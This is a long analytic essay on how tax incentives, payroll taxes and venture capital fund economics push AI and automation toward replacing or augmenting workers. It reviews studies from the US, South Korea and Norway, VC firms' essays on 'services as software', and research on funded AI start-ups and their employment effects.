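Total employment can stay the same while companies replace one kind of worker with another. Tuzel and Zhang (2021), in *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs*, tested whether this happens using data on occupations and computer purchases at individual workplaces. They studied Section 179, a federal rule that lets small businesses deduct equipment purchases immediately up to a limit. Some states apply the federal limit to their own taxes, but *Government Investment Stimulus and Household Balance Sheet Externalities* notes that many others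 deviate from it. This variation let Tuzel and Zhang compare eligible and ineligible companies as states made their deductions more generous.

Companies eligible for the tax breaks immediately bought more equipment and hired more skilled employees. Within two years they also cut employees who did routine tasks. The hiring and the cuts roughly cancelled out, so the effect on total employment was statistically insignificant. A study that counted only total jobs would have missed the shift from routine to skilled workers.

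The total effect also depends on when it is measured. Ohrn (2017), in *The Effect of Tax Incentives on U.S. Manufacturing*, found that state versions of both incentives raised factory investment significantly but affected employment and production only several years later.

The tax break most similar to one for software was a British allowance for information and communication technology. Gaggl and Wright, in *A Short-Run View of What Computers Do*, found that the technology that companies bought with it mainly complemented non-routine mental work, and that inequality within those companies increased. Their study covers only the short run, and its findings may not apply to current AI, which can do much of the non-routine mental work that earlier software supported.

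### South Korea reduces a tax credit

South Korea provides a test in the opposite direction. From 2002 the government paid part of the cost of automation equipment, including industrial robots, through a tax credit. In 2018 it cut the credit, a change newspapers called a robot tax. The rate fell from 5 to 3 percent for medium-sized companies and from 3 to 1 percent for large ones, but stayed at 7 percent for small companies.

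In *Essays on the Real Effects of Taxation*, Braun (2026) reports a study of the cut that she conducted with four co-authors. They estimate that Korean industries installed about 30 percent fewer robots a year afterward than the same industries in Japan. Within Korea, installations fell more in industries where the cut affected more companies.

The two-point cut in the credit probably reduced robot purchases, but not by the full 30 percent. It adds $2,000 to the cost of a $100,000 robot, so each 1 percent increase in price would have to reduce purchases by about 15 percent to explain the whole fall. Korean installations were already falling in 2017, when the government announced the cut, even though companies had a reason to buy before the credit shrank. The government also cut large companies' tax credits for safety equipment and research.

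The effect on jobs was smaller. Employment at affected companies rose 2 percent relative to small companies, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Braun and her co-authors split the companies by size and age, as a rough guide to how easily they could raise money. Companies with easier access to money employed about 4 percent more people, but their spending on staff did not rise significantly, so the new workers were probably low-paid. Companies with less access cut their total investment and did not hire.

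Braun and her co-authors conclude that the old credit had led the better-funded companies to buy too many robots, and that these companies replaced robots with workers and other equipment. The companies' sales and profits did rise, but the data do not identify robots and the companies did not reduce their total investment, so the switch from robots to workers is an inference. Braun also describes a study by Kang and colleagues, who found that employment rose by about 3.8 percent in companies with revenue between 50 and 200 billion won (roughly $40 million to $150 million), while earnings per worker fell. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an evaluation suggesting that the policy may be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

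### Norway raises the tax on wages

Machines' tax advantage over workers in the United States comes mostly from taxes on wages, so the most relevant experiment may be one that changed those taxes. To support remote regions, Norway charged employers a payroll tax of between 0 and 14.1 percent, depending on where each employee lived. After European regulators objected, Norway began raising the lower rates in 2004. In 2006 the regulators unexpectedly accepted the old system, and rates returned to their earlier levels in 2007.

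*Taxing Labor* (Ku, Schönberg and Schreiner, 2026) compared 2,016 companies that faced a rise of at least three percentage points with 9,852 that faced a smaller rise or none. The groups differed by 5.8 points on average. The table shows how the more affected companies changed relative to the others from 2004 to 2010.

| Outcome | Relative change at the more affected companies |
|---|---|
| Employment | −6% |
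| Sales | No clear change |
| Capital investment per worker | +15% |
| Share of companies importing automation equipment | +2 points, from 24% |
| Share introducing innovations that reduce labor costs | +7 points, from 19% |
| Share introducing new products | No clear change |
| Value added per worker | +6% |
| Total factor productivity (output relative to all labor and capital used) | +0.4% |
| Labor share | −5% |

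These companies sold as much as before with fewer people, and their overall efficiency barely improved. This is close to what Acemoglu calls so-so automation. They mostly cut jobs by hiring less, so existing employees were no more likely to end up out of work, but their pay did not rise when output per worker increased. Employment did not recover after the tax came back down.

Hourly wages changed little relative to those at the other companies, which contradicts the view that employees bear the whole payroll tax through lower pay. But the Norwegian tax increase lasted only three years, and wages may adjust more fully to a tax that has existed for decades, like the American one.

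This is also one of the few studies of how taxes affect what companies invent. The more affected companies increased their research spending by about a fifth and focused on saving labor rather than developing new products. But the share of companies doing any research fell by 7 percentage points, so the increase came from a smaller group. The innovation results are only marginally significant, and Ku and colleagues had to compare different companies before and after the change because few appeared in the survey in both periods.

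### Why the results differ

A tax break for equipment and a tax on wages both encourage companies to use machines, but the tax break lowers companies' costs while the wage tax raises them. The scale effect, which is the change in employment as companies grow or shrink, therefore adds jobs in the American studies and, if anything, removes them in Norway.

Whether tax breaks replace workers also depends on the kind of equipment. A third of the employees in the industries that Garrett and colleagues classify as most affected worked in hotels and restaurants, where a new oven doesn't replace the cook. Tuzel and Zhang had data on computers, which do take over routine office tasks, and the Korean credit was specifically for automation.

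Results for companies can also differ from results for the economy. According to Acemoglu et al. (2025), most studies of individual companies find that those adopting robots increase employment. Curtis and colleagues cite research showing that robots can still reduce employment in a region, because highly automated companies take business from competitors that employ more people. Company size may matter too. *Automation, Firm size and Skill Groups* (Tiedtke, 2025) found that automation in Portugal created jobs in small firms and eliminated them in larger ones.

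### How much taxes could matter for AI

Studies of bonus depreciation provide the least evidence about software. They measure its effects in industries that deduct equipment slowly. Companies deduct software and computers relatively quickly, so industries that rely on software are more likely to be in the comparison group. The 2025 American law is too recent for studies of this kind, which need several years of data. It also applied to the whole country during an AI boom that would have raised spending anyway, so economists will struggle to isolate its effect.

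The formula gives a rough estimate of the effect on jobs. Suppose software makes up 10 percent of an office's costs, η is 2, and the 2025 law makes the software 1.7 percent cheaper to use, as the Congressional Research Service calculated. If σ is 0.73, as it is for factories' non-production staff, an office of 1,000 people would gain about two jobs. If AI raised σ to 5, the office would lose about five jobs. Both effects would be larger if AI made up a larger share of costs.

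The cash that companies save by deducting costs early may matter more than the lower price, because it could speed up data center construction. But faster construction would expand the supply of computing for all uses.

Governments can also offer far larger incentives than economists have studied. South Korea's 2025 tax reform gives medium-sized and large companies a 15 percent credit for investment in AI data centers, and small companies 25 percent, according to Asia Business Daily's *Expanded AI Tax Benefits... Tax Credits for K-Webtoon Production Costs*. Park and Shin (2025), in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Robots for Employment and Labor Productivity*, found that Korean companies adopting AI increased employment, at first only in temporary jobs, but that the labor share fell. They studied adoption in general, so their results do not show what a tax credit would do.

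Taxes could have a larger effect on what developers choose to build. If employers bore all of their 7.65 percent share of the US payroll tax, and inventors responded to labor costs as strongly as the machinery makers that Hémous and colleagues studied, the tax would raise automation patents by roughly 17 to 28 percent. If workers bore it through lower pay, the effect would be zero. The calculation also extrapolates well beyond the small wage differences used to make the estimate, and AI developers may respond differently. Still, it suggests that if taxes push inventors toward automation, the long-standing tax on wages is probably more responsible than the recent tax breaks for software.

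## How venture capitalists choose what to fund

Start-ups that make no profit get little from tax deductions, so venture capital funds are their most important investors. The partners who run a fund look for companies that could become very large, whether they automate or augment work, and those companies need large markets. Since about 2024, several venture firms have told founders that the largest market for AI is the money employers spend on wages.

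### How a fund makes money

A venture fund makes its profit when another company buys one of its start-ups or when a start-up lists its shares on a stock market. Investors call either event an exit. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019) write in *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* that a fund's ten-year life can typically be extended to thirteen years. The partners usually charge a yearly fee of about 2 percent of the fund. They also keep about 20 percent of the profit, but only after the outside investors have recovered their money.

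Suppose a fund raises $200 million and pays $40 million in fees over ten years, leaving $160 million to invest. To triple the outside investors' money, the fund must collect $700 million from its companies, because its managers keep 20 percent of the $500 million profit. If the fund owns 15 percent of each company at exit, those companies must be worth about $4.7 billion in total. Without the fees and the managers' share of the profit, they would need to be worth $4 billion. SaaStr's *Why VCs Need Unicorns Just to Survive*, written for software founders, uses a target of four times the fund before costs and arrives at $5.3 billion across about 30 companies.

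The venture firm Correlation Ventures analyzed about 21,000 financings and found that 65 percent returned less than the investors had put in and fewer than 4 percent returned at least ten times the money, according to The VC Corner's *Everything You Knew About VC Fund Math Is Wrong*. If the $200 million fund makes 30 equal investments, it should expect about 20 to lose money. Suppose those 20 return nothing and another nine triple their money. The fund then has $144 million, and the last company must supply the remaining $556 million, which requires an exit at $3.7 billion.

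Exits of that size are rare. Founder Collective's *$1B Funds Require Outcomes That Are Rarer Than You Think* counts about 450 companies that passed $1 billion, out of roughly 100,000 venture-backed companies founded since 2000. The partners cannot predict which investment will be the exception, so they want every company they back to have a chance of returning the whole fund by itself. The table shows what this means for the $200 million fund with a 15 percent stake. The last two columns assume that a buyer pays ten times yearly revenue and that the start-up wins a fifth of its market.

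| Value at exit | Fund receives | Share of the fund returned | Yearly revenue needed | Size of market needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $15 million | 8% | $10 million | $50 million |
| $500 million | $75 million | 38% | $50 million | $250 million |
| $1.33 billion | $200 million | 100% | $133 million | $667 million |
| $4 billion | $600 million | 300% | $400 million | $2 billion |

A $100 million sale may make a company's founder rich, but it hardly changes the returns of the venture fund that backed it. Even a $500 million sale can disappoint investors. SaaStr's *VCs Need You to Be a Potential Fund Returner When They Invest* gives the example of a $150 million fund whose stake has shrunk to 10 percent. The fund gets $50 million from such a sale, a third of what it raised. Partners therefore tend to reject products for small markets, however useful or profitable.

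How large a company must become to be worth funding depends on the size of the fund. Tunguz's *How to Align Founder and VC Incentives* compares a $50 million fund, which does well if its successful companies are worth $150 million each, with a $500 million fund, which needs $400 million each. The requirement grows more slowly than the fund because the larger fund buys bigger stakes in more companies. Small funds can therefore back products for narrower markets. A $20 billion fund with 15 percent stakes would need companies worth a combined $400 billion to collect three times its money. Carta's *VC Math Is Not Broken It's Just Not One Asset Class Anymore* notes that investors in the newest giant funds are not blindly expecting a threefold return, and that many funds keep their shares after a company lists, so this simple arithmetic fits traditional funds best.

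Time also constrains what venture capitalists fund. Those surveyed by Gompers and colleagues wanted, on average, 5.5 times their money from an investment and a return of 31 percent a year. At that rate, money takes a little over six years to grow 5.5-fold. A technology that needs fifteen years of research, or that depends on an occupation that does not exist yet, is a poor fit. The economists Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda argue more generally in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (2020) that only a very narrow band of innovations meets the requirements of institutional venture investors, and that a small number of those investors influence where much of the money for radical new technology goes.

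Tools for workers can have large markets too, so this arithmetic favors automation only if products that do the work sell for much more than products that help workers do it.

### What investors say they look for

Venture capitalists say the founding team matters more than the market when they choose investments. Gompers and colleagues surveyed 885 of them at 681 firms. Ninety-five percent of firms called the team important, and 47 percent called it the most important factor. For the market, the figures were 68 and 8 percent. Investors who specialize in information technology gave the market more weight, at 80 and 13 percent, but half of them still put the team first.

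Market size can strongly influence what gets funded even though it did not rank first in the survey by Gompers and colleagues. Firms considered about 100 companies for every investment they made, and technology specialists considered about 150. Partners may quickly reject companies with tiny markets, then choose among the rest by the quality of their founders. The survey had no question about the order of their decisions, so it cannot show whether they work this way. But 46 percent of firms named the exit they expected as the most important factor in the price they offered for a stake, more than named any other factor, and a large exit is hard to expect in a small market.

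The survey also suggests that few partners do careful financial calculations. Twenty percent of firms, and 31 percent of early-stage investors, do not forecast a company's cash flows. Forty-four percent often make decisions on gut feeling. In follow-up interviews, some said they sought out fashionable sectors because they thought their own investors paid them to, while others avoided such sectors. A persuasive story about an enormous market could therefore matter more than a calculation.

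People may not know, or may not admit, what influences them, so an experiment is useful. *Attracting Early Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2014) reports one run with AngelList, a website that connects start-ups with individual investors. In the summer of 2013, the researchers sent about 17,000 emails about 21 real start-ups to some 4,500 investors. AngelList normally included details of the founders, the company's progress and its existing investors when these were impressive enough. The researchers randomly left out some of these details, so that different people received different versions of an email about the same company, and recorded who clicked to learn more.

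Investors clicked on 16.5 percent of the emails about start-ups that they opened. Information about the team raised that rate by 2.2 percentage points, or about 13 percent. Information about the company's progress or its current investors had no significant effect on average, though the least experienced investors responded to all three kinds of information. Investors who specialized in a start-up's sector could judge its idea for themselves, yet they responded to the team as strongly as everyone else. In *Shai Bernstein* (Zimmerman 2015), an account of the study for Stanford's business school, Bernstein takes this to mean that investors care about both a team's ability to carry out an idea and what the team's choice of idea implies about the idea's quality.

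However, every version of an email described the start-up's idea and potential market, so the experiment did not test whether market size matters. It also measured clicks, which come long before a decision to invest, and its subjects were individual investors, who do not have to earn back the value of a fund. The survey and the experiment do establish that investors choose founders as much as products. The founders then decide what to build, and they have good reason to learn which products their investors want.

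### From software budgets to payrolls

Founders can learn what venture firms want to fund from the essays the firms publish. Many of these essays discuss a company's addressable market, which is the total spending its product could in principle capture. A company that sells ordinary software estimates this by multiplying its number of potential customers by the software's price. Several venture firms now argue that a company whose AI does the work should count the wages paid for that work.

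*AI leads a service as software paradigm shift*, by the venture firm Foundation Capital, compares the revenue of Salesforce, which makes software for sales teams, with what companies worldwide spend on sales and marketing salaries. Salesforce's revenue is about $35 billion a year, and the salaries total $1.1 trillion. The firm puts the whole opportunity at $4.6 trillion, half of it salaries in sales and marketing, software engineering, security and human resources, and half spending on outsourced services.

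The $4.6 trillion total is questionable. Its $2.3 trillion for outsourced services equals the research firm Gartner's 2028 forecast for IT services alone, and the essay that gives the total puts actual 2024 spending on IT services at $1.5 trillion. The total also probably counts some engineers' pay twice, since outsourcing companies employ many of the world's programmers and pay them from client fees. A year later, Foundation Capital's *The $4.6T Services-as-Software opportunity* described the $4.6 trillion as what companies already spend each year and compared it with a $200 billion market for online software.

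Other firms make the same comparison with different numbers. Madrona's *Service as Software* compares a $900 billion market for business software with labor spending in the tens of trillions and concludes that "the biggest opportunity for AI is targeting labor directly." It also claims that companies spend hundreds of dollars on wages for every dollar on software, but its own figures do not support this. Sequoia Capital's *Services* (2026) says that companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar on software, and defines the addressable market as "all labour spend in a category", whether a company employs the workers or pays a contractor.

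All these figures measure work at today's prices, so they are a poor guide to how much revenue investors can expect. A start-up that replaces workers has to charge less than they do. If AI did $4.6 trillion of work for a tenth of the price, the start-ups would share $460 billion, about twice the market for online software, and customers would keep the rest. Lower prices might lead customers to buy more work, which would raise the start-ups' revenue.

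The essays are also advertisements. Foundation Capital, Madrona and Sequoia Capital each invite founders to get in touch, and the first two name companies they have already funded. The essays are good evidence of the pitches partners want to hear, but weaker evidence of what those partners fund. Founders who read them learn to describe a product as a replacement for employees, and may do so even if customers use it as a tool.

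Two of the three imaginary products for aircraft mechanics show how this way of counting favors automation. The 161,000 mechanics in the United States earn about $12.7 billion a year. If airlines paid $2,000 a year per mechanic for the AMT Assistant, which supports trained mechanics, the whole market would be $322 million. With the assumptions in the earlier table, the start-up would be worth $644 million and return about half of the $200 million fund. If the Aviation Maintenance Automator did the mechanics' work for half their pay, its market would be $6.4 billion, and by the same calculation the start-up would return more than nine times the fund.

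AMT Liftoff does worst because almost nobody maintains spacecraft yet, so there is no payroll or software budget to count. Investors sometimes fund markets that do not exist, but the founder has to persuade them without the most convenient measure of market size. This difficulty is a more specific reason to expect too little investment in new tasks than the claim that investors like automation.

### Selling the tool or doing the work

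Sequoia Capital distinguishes copilots, which are products that professionals use, from autopilots, which deliver finished work to the professional's client or employer. Its example is a company that might pay $10,000 a year for QuickBooks, a bookkeeping program, and $120,000 for an accountant to close the books. A start-up with 10,000 such customers would have annual revenue of $100 million if it sold them the tool, or $600 million if it did the accountant's work for half the price. If the start-up were valued at ten times revenue and a venture fund owned 15 percent of it, the fund would get back $150 million from the tool or $900 million from the accounting service, so only the accounting service would pay back a $200 million fund.

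But the two kinds of revenue are not equally valuable. Software costs little to deliver to one more customer, while a service company has to pay people to check the work and handle exceptions. Madrona admits that venture investors traditionally disliked service businesses because they had low margins, were hard to grow and sold for less. *Unbundling the BPO* (Tan 2025), written for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that most outsourcing companies add 20 to 30 percent to the cost of their labor. At a 25 percent markup, a company charges $125 for $100 of labor and keeps 20 percent of its revenue.

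| What the start-up sells | Yearly price | Share of revenue kept after delivery | Gross profit from 10,000 customers | Customers needed to match the tool's gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | $10,000 | 80% | $80 million | 10,000 |
| Finished accounts, delivered almost entirely by software | $60,000 | 80% | $480 million | 1,667 |
| Finished accounts, with substantial human checking | $60,000 | 50% | $300 million | 2,667 |
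| Finished accounts, at an outsourcer's margin | $60,000 | 20% | $120 million | 6,667 |

With an outsourcer's margin, the advantage of doing the work falls from six times to one and a half times, and it disappears if a third of the customers prefer to keep their accountants. The argument for autopilots depends on AI becoming reliable enough that few people have to check it. Investors who expect this will find the second row of the table more realistic, while those who have watched service companies struggle will favor the last.

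The price of finished accounts may also fall. Foundation Capital writes that all start-ups can use the same underlying models and that nearly every AI product now looks the same. If competition lowered the price to $20,000, a service that kept half its revenue would earn $100 million, only a little more than the tool. Tools face the same competition, but their prices have less far to fall.

Besides market size, Sequoia Capital gives another reason for start-ups to sell finished work rather than tools. A start-up that sells a tool risks losing its customers when the next general-purpose model can do what the tool does. A start-up that sells finished accounts can do the job better and at lower cost with each new model. That advantage protects the start-up only if its customers cannot use the new model to do their own accounts or buy from a rival that uses it.

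The tool's price in this comparison is also based on what companies now pay for bookkeeping software, which may be too low. A tool that lets a $120,000 accountant do a quarter more work is worth up to $30,000 a year to an employer who needs the extra work. If the start-up could charge half of that, it would earn $150 million from its 10,000 customers. To charge $60,000 on the same terms, it would need a tool that doubled the accountant's output, and an employer who wanted twice as much accounting. Most companies have only one set of books to close, so they would gain from such a tool mainly by employing fewer accountants. Where customers want much more of a service than they can now afford, as may be true of software, a tool that helps workers could earn as much as one that replaces them.

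### Whose work comes first

Sequoia Capital advises founders to start with tasks that companies already outsource. These companies have accepted that outsiders can do the work, have a budget for it and are used to paying for a result. Sequoia calls replacing a contractor a "vendor swap" and replacing employees a "reorg". It advises founders to expand later into work that companies do themselves. Tan also recommends targeting outsourcing and puts the industry's size at more than $300 billion in 2024, including over $100 billion in customer support.

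If start-ups follow this advice, the first people to lose work will often be contractors' employees, many of them abroad. India alone exports about $240 billion of IT services a year, according to Foundation Capital. The customer's own staff may be unaffected or even gain. Tan expects coding assistants to let companies build more software with the engineers they have, and so need fewer outsourced programmers. The same product would then augment one group of engineers and replace another, so an investor could truthfully describe it as either augmentation or automation.

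Some of the work that venture capitalists want AI to do is not being done by anyone now. Sequoia Capital notes that most large companies negotiate seriously with only their biggest fifth of suppliers, because employing people to deal with the rest would cost too much. Sequoia also reports that the United States has lost about 340,000 accountants in five years while demand for accounting grew, so an AI accounting service might fill vacancies before it took jobs. But Sequoia still counts all the labor spending in a category as the addressable market for autopilots, and a start-up can capture most of that only by doing work that people are paid to do today.

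### Why copilots may sell first

Sequoia Capital acknowledges that the fastest-growing AI companies of 2025 sold copilots. Copilots are easier to adopt because the professional who buys one decides when to use it, corrects its mistakes and takes responsibility for the result, and nobody has to reorganize a department.

Foundation Capital, which promotes the opposite model, describes how hard it is to sell. Buyers have heard many exaggerated claims and want proof on their own data before they sign. When a start-up claims to automate a whole job, the buyer expects its AI to handle every exception that a person would, including disputes with suppliers and emergency purchases. The start-up must therefore send engineers to work in the customer's offices, sometimes for weeks, to learn rules that employees have never written down. If the trial fails, the start-up earns nothing for this work. Foundation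 Capital calls this "a cost of sale crisis", though it expects later sales to become cheaper as start-ups reuse what they have learned.

Charging for results is also difficult. Start-ups that sell AI sales representatives promise to find their clients new customers, but how many the AI finds depends heavily on what the client sells and to whom. Most of these start-ups charge for tasks or usage instead. Some investors also doubt that one company can handle both the technology and the service well. Tan writes that such businesses have historically struggled because it is hard to build a first-class product while running a labor-intensive operation, although she thinks modern AI makes the combination more feasible.

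For a fund with ten years to return its money, a copilot that sells quickly can be the better investment even if the market for finished work is eventually larger. In the accounting example, a service that keeps half its revenue must win more than a quarter of the 10,000 customers to match the tool's gross profit. If that takes eight years, most of the fund's life has passed. The fund's structure therefore pushes partners in two directions, toward the largest market and toward whatever customers will buy soon.

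Founders may try to satisfy both by starting with a copilot and changing it later. Sequoia Capital expects many copilot companies to attempt this in 2026, citing Harvey, which sells AI to law firms and is moving toward doing legal work itself. The change is commercially awkward because a company that sells finished contracts competes with the lawyers who buy its tool. Sequoia sees this as an opening for start-ups such as Crosby, which sells contract work directly to the companies that need it and has no law firms as customers.

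Sequoia also expects copilots and autopilots to converge as AI systems collect data on good professional judgment, though it gives only a few examples. If it is right, the lawyers and accountants who correct a copilot's drafts are supplying the data that a later version needs to work without them. Whether a product is called a copilot or an autopilot when a fund invests will then be a poor guide to what it does by the time the fund sells its stake.

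## What AI startups have been funded to do

Venture firms' investments are better evidence of what they want than their essays are. Since 2024, several research teams have matched funded AI start-ups to the work people do and found that the start-ups concentrate on software and office work. No team has directly measured how many of the products replace workers and how many assist them.

### Where the money went

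Investors put $330.9 billion into start-ups worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, up from $128.6 billion in the previous quarter, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026). The earlier record was $210.8 billion, in the fourth quarter of 2021. Digital Applied's *AI Venture Funding 2026* (2026), which uses figures from the company database Crunchbase, gives $300 billion for the first quarter and puts AI's share at about 80 percent, or $242 billion. Four companies received $188 billion. If all four count as AI companies, all other AI start-ups received the remaining $54 billion.

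Estimates of AI's share of venture funding in 2025 differ widely. The blog post *Do AI-enabled companies need fewer people?* quotes Crunchbase figures of $211 billion for AI out of a total of $425 billion, or about half. Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) puts the share at just over a quarter, up from 7 percent in 2023.

These totals are weak evidence about automation, because customers can use a general-purpose model either to replace workers or to equip them. Most AI start-ups build products on top of such models. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, used language models and web searches to classify start-ups listed in Crunchbase. Among those whose product depends on generative AI, only 1.3 percent build the underlying models, infrastructure or data. About 57 percent put AI into a product for a particular industry or workflow, and about 10 percent sell autonomous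 agents. Any tilt toward automation should therefore be easiest to see among the many companies that receive a small part of the money.

### Do start-ups build what workers want?

Much of the research uses data from Y Combinator, an American accelerator that invests a standard $500,000 in each start-up it accepts and publishes a description of each. Researchers can have a language model read thousands of these descriptions at little cost.

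In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked whether start-ups work on tasks that people would like to hand over to AI. They surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations that mainly use computers. For each of 844 tasks, workers rated how much they wanted an AI system to do it completely, and AI experts rated how well current systems could do it. The researchers used these ratings to sort the tasks into four groups.

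| Group | Workers' desire for automation | AI's ability, according to experts | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Green light" | High | High | 43.1% |
| "R&D opportunity" | High | Low | 12.7% |
| "Red light" | Low | High | 31.6% |
| "Low priority" | Low | Low | 12.6% |

A language model then identified 1,723 AI companies among the 5,156 on Y Combinator's website and judged which tasks each company's intended users perform. Shao and colleagues found 41 percent of the matches in the two groups with low desire, which they call a critical mismatch. But those groups contain 44 percent of the tasks, so choosing tasks at random would have put slightly more matches there. Shao and colleagues also found no significant difference between the groups in the number of companies per task. Start-ups seem to be overlooking workers' wishes more than deliberately going against them. The imbalance between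 occupations is clearer, since the five with the most matches are all in computing or business analysis.

The ratings are also noisy. After adjusting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, only about 5 percent of the remaining variation came from differences between tasks. The four groups' shares stayed similar when Shao and colleagues used only the 238 tasks with the clearest ratings.

The study provides less evidence about worker replacement than its categories suggest. In 69 percent of the favorable answers about automating a task completely, workers said it would free up time for more valuable work. A company that automates a task people dislike may therefore be augmenting them. The matching rule also links products to their users, so it may undercount products that replace people. It would match bookkeeping software to bookkeepers, but it could miss a service that sells finished accounts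 to their employer, or match that service to the manager who buys it.

Shao and colleagues also asked workers to rate how much they would need to collaborate with an AI system on each task. In 47 of the 104 occupations, the most common answer was an equal partnership. The researchers applied this scale only to tasks. Rating each start-up's product on it would have come closer to measuring whether funding favors automation or augmentation.

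### Start-ups compared with researchers

In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to build a test of how well AI systems do professional work. They chose 35 occupations whose workers wanted to delegate and whose combined pay was large. A language model matched 2,089 of 2,283 AI companies funded by Y Combinator, and 2,932 of 3,516 research papers about AI agents, to at least one of these occupations.

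The share of start-ups focused on customer service representatives was 4.6 percentage points higher than the share of papers, and for financial managers the gap was 4.4 points. For computer and information research scientists, the share of papers was 20.5 points higher. Li and colleagues conclude that start-ups spread toward more lucrative occupations, but their comparison is with research papers, and part of the gap probably arises because researchers write so much about their own field. The higher start-up share for customer service fits the advice of Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz to start with outsourced work, of which customer support is a large part.

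Start-ups were also more common in occupations where AI models scored worse on the test, with a correlation of −0.34. With 35 occupations, this correlation is barely statistically significant. If it is real, it is evidence against the idea that start-ups simply go where AI already works best, and it may mean that founders see more opportunity in unsolved problems. The sample cannot show whether start-ups avoid or prefer occupations whose workers did not want to delegate, because Li and colleagues left those occupations out.

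### Which occupations are exposed

In *Follow the money*, Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues (2024) compared 958 AI companies funded by Y Combinator with 1,016 occupations. For each pair, they asked the language model Llama 3 whether the company's product could directly replace humans in some of the job's tasks. An occupation's exposure score, from 0 to 1, depends on the number of yes answers.

General office clerks had the highest score, and data scientists and market research analysts were also near the top. Judges, pediatric surgeons and athletes were near the bottom. Database administrators scored about 0.8 and lawyers about 0.05, although an older index based on the abilities each job requires rates them almost equally exposed to AI. Fenoaltea and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to ethical concerns and the cost of errors. The low score for lawyers may also reflect the sample,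 which includes only Y Combinator companies. Investors have backed legal companies such as Harvey, so the score does not mean that venture capital avoids legal work.

The journal version of the study, also called *Follow the money* (2026), repeats the analysis with 830 European start-ups that had raised at least $500,000. The results were highly correlated with the original ones, which makes it less likely that the ranking of occupations reflects one accelerator's preferences.

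Exposure in this sense does not mean that workers will be replaced, and Fenoaltea and colleagues describe their index as neutral between replacing workers and augmenting them. A company counts toward an occupation's exposure if its product can take over even one of the occupation's tasks. For office clerks, Llama 3 counted Nowadays, which sells an event-planning "copilot" that contacts venues, negotiates and handles the paperwork. A clerk could use it to organize more events, or an employer could use it to do without the clerk. Fenoaltea and colleagues also tried a stricter question, whether the company had designed its product to replace people, and got nearly the same ranking. This may be because most products that can replace workers are designed to do so, but it is at least as likely that the company descriptions contain too little information for the model to tell the difference.

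One of their findings does suggest a tilt toward automation. Some occupations score high on the ability-based index but attract few start-ups, and a separate measure rates these as the jobs AI is most likely to complement. Start-ups therefore seem to prefer jobs that AI is more likely to replace. This evidence is weak because the measure describes occupations, not the products that start-ups sell to them.

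### What AI did to start-ups' own staff

Start-ups' own use of AI is easier to observe than their customers'. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) followed 94,789 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021, using funding databases and LinkedIn profiles. They estimated each company's exposure, meaning the share of its work that generative AI could do, from the occupations it employed just before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They then compared how more and less exposed companies changed up to August 2025. The table shows the estimated effect on a company whose work was entirely exposed, relative to one with no exposure.

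| Outcome | Change after ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Employment | −7.5% |
| Employment, if all the exposed work is core to the job | about −14% |
| Employment, if all the exposed work is supplementary | about +19% |
| Chance of receiving a venture capital round | +21% |
| Chance of receiving a late-stage round | +59% |
| Total money raised | about +50% |

Hardly any start-up comes close to full exposure. Average exposure is 31 percent (Gupta and colleagues also use a figure of about 40 percent for the median company), which implies a 2 to 3 percent fall in employment. The losses fell mainly on junior staff and people in hands-on roles. Start-ups hired at about the same rate as before, but more people left. Many of those who left took lower-paid jobs, and some were out of work for six months or more.

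Generative AI reduced employment where it could do a job's core tasks and raised it where it could do only supplementary ones, such as documentation. A start-up that sells one general-purpose assistant could therefore replace employees at some customers and augment them at others.

Gupta and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that venture-funded start-ups cut staff more than others did. But employment fell by about 19 percent in fully exposed companies whose founders had computer science degrees, compared with 3 to 5 percent where founders lacked a technical background. Founders' skills therefore explain the cuts better than investor pressure does.

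Investors gave more money to exposed start-ups afterward. Faster growth may have attracted them, since these companies' contributions on the code-sharing platform GitHub rose by 64 percent, but the study cannot separate this motive from a preference for small payrolls. Revelio Labs, which supplied the employment data, reports that start-ups also hired more slowly after their Series A rounds (usually the first large venture investment) in 2024 and 2025 than between 2020 and 2022.

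Gupta and colleagues also used deal sizes, which most studies of funded AI ignore. They examined 15,830 first funding rounds between 2020 and 2024. They measured each venture firm's exposure to AI by how much of its money had gone, before ChatGPT's release, to markets where start-ups employ people whose work AI can do. After the release, the more exposed firms cut their average first investment by about 12 percent and made 7 to 8 percent more investments, so their total spending changed little. By this measure, a market full of programmers is exposed whether its companies sell replacements for accountants or tools for them. The deal sizes therefore show that start-ups have become cheaper to run, but they don't show which kind of product investors prefer.

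Gupta and colleagues found that in markets above the median exposure, the number of new start-ups rose by about 6 percent and total start-up employment hardly changed. Elena Simintzi, a co-author, said in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* (2026) that "we can create not more jobs, but more firms." Bena and colleagues found that more exposed industries gained 20 percent more new firms and that employment in new firms rose by 7 percent, even though each firm was smaller. The two results are compatible because Gupta and colleagues also count the jobs that existing start-ups cut.

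Differences between the periods before and after ChatGPT's release may not all be due to generative AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that unemployment risk in the most exposed occupations began to rise before the release, so something else may have hurt the same workers. Gupta and colleagues found no such early divergence among the start-ups they studied, and their estimates hold when they exclude technology industries or companies with venture funding. These results make another cause less likely but don't rule it out.

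### Evidence from usage and patents

The Anthropic Economic Index classifies uses of the company's model, Claude, as automation, where the model does a task with little human involvement, or augmentation, where the person and the model work on it together. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which uses data from August 2025, reports that about 85 percent of the tasks in the US government's occupational database had no Claude queries. For most tasks, the numbers of automation and augmentation queries were similar, and only a small percentage had far more of one than the other.

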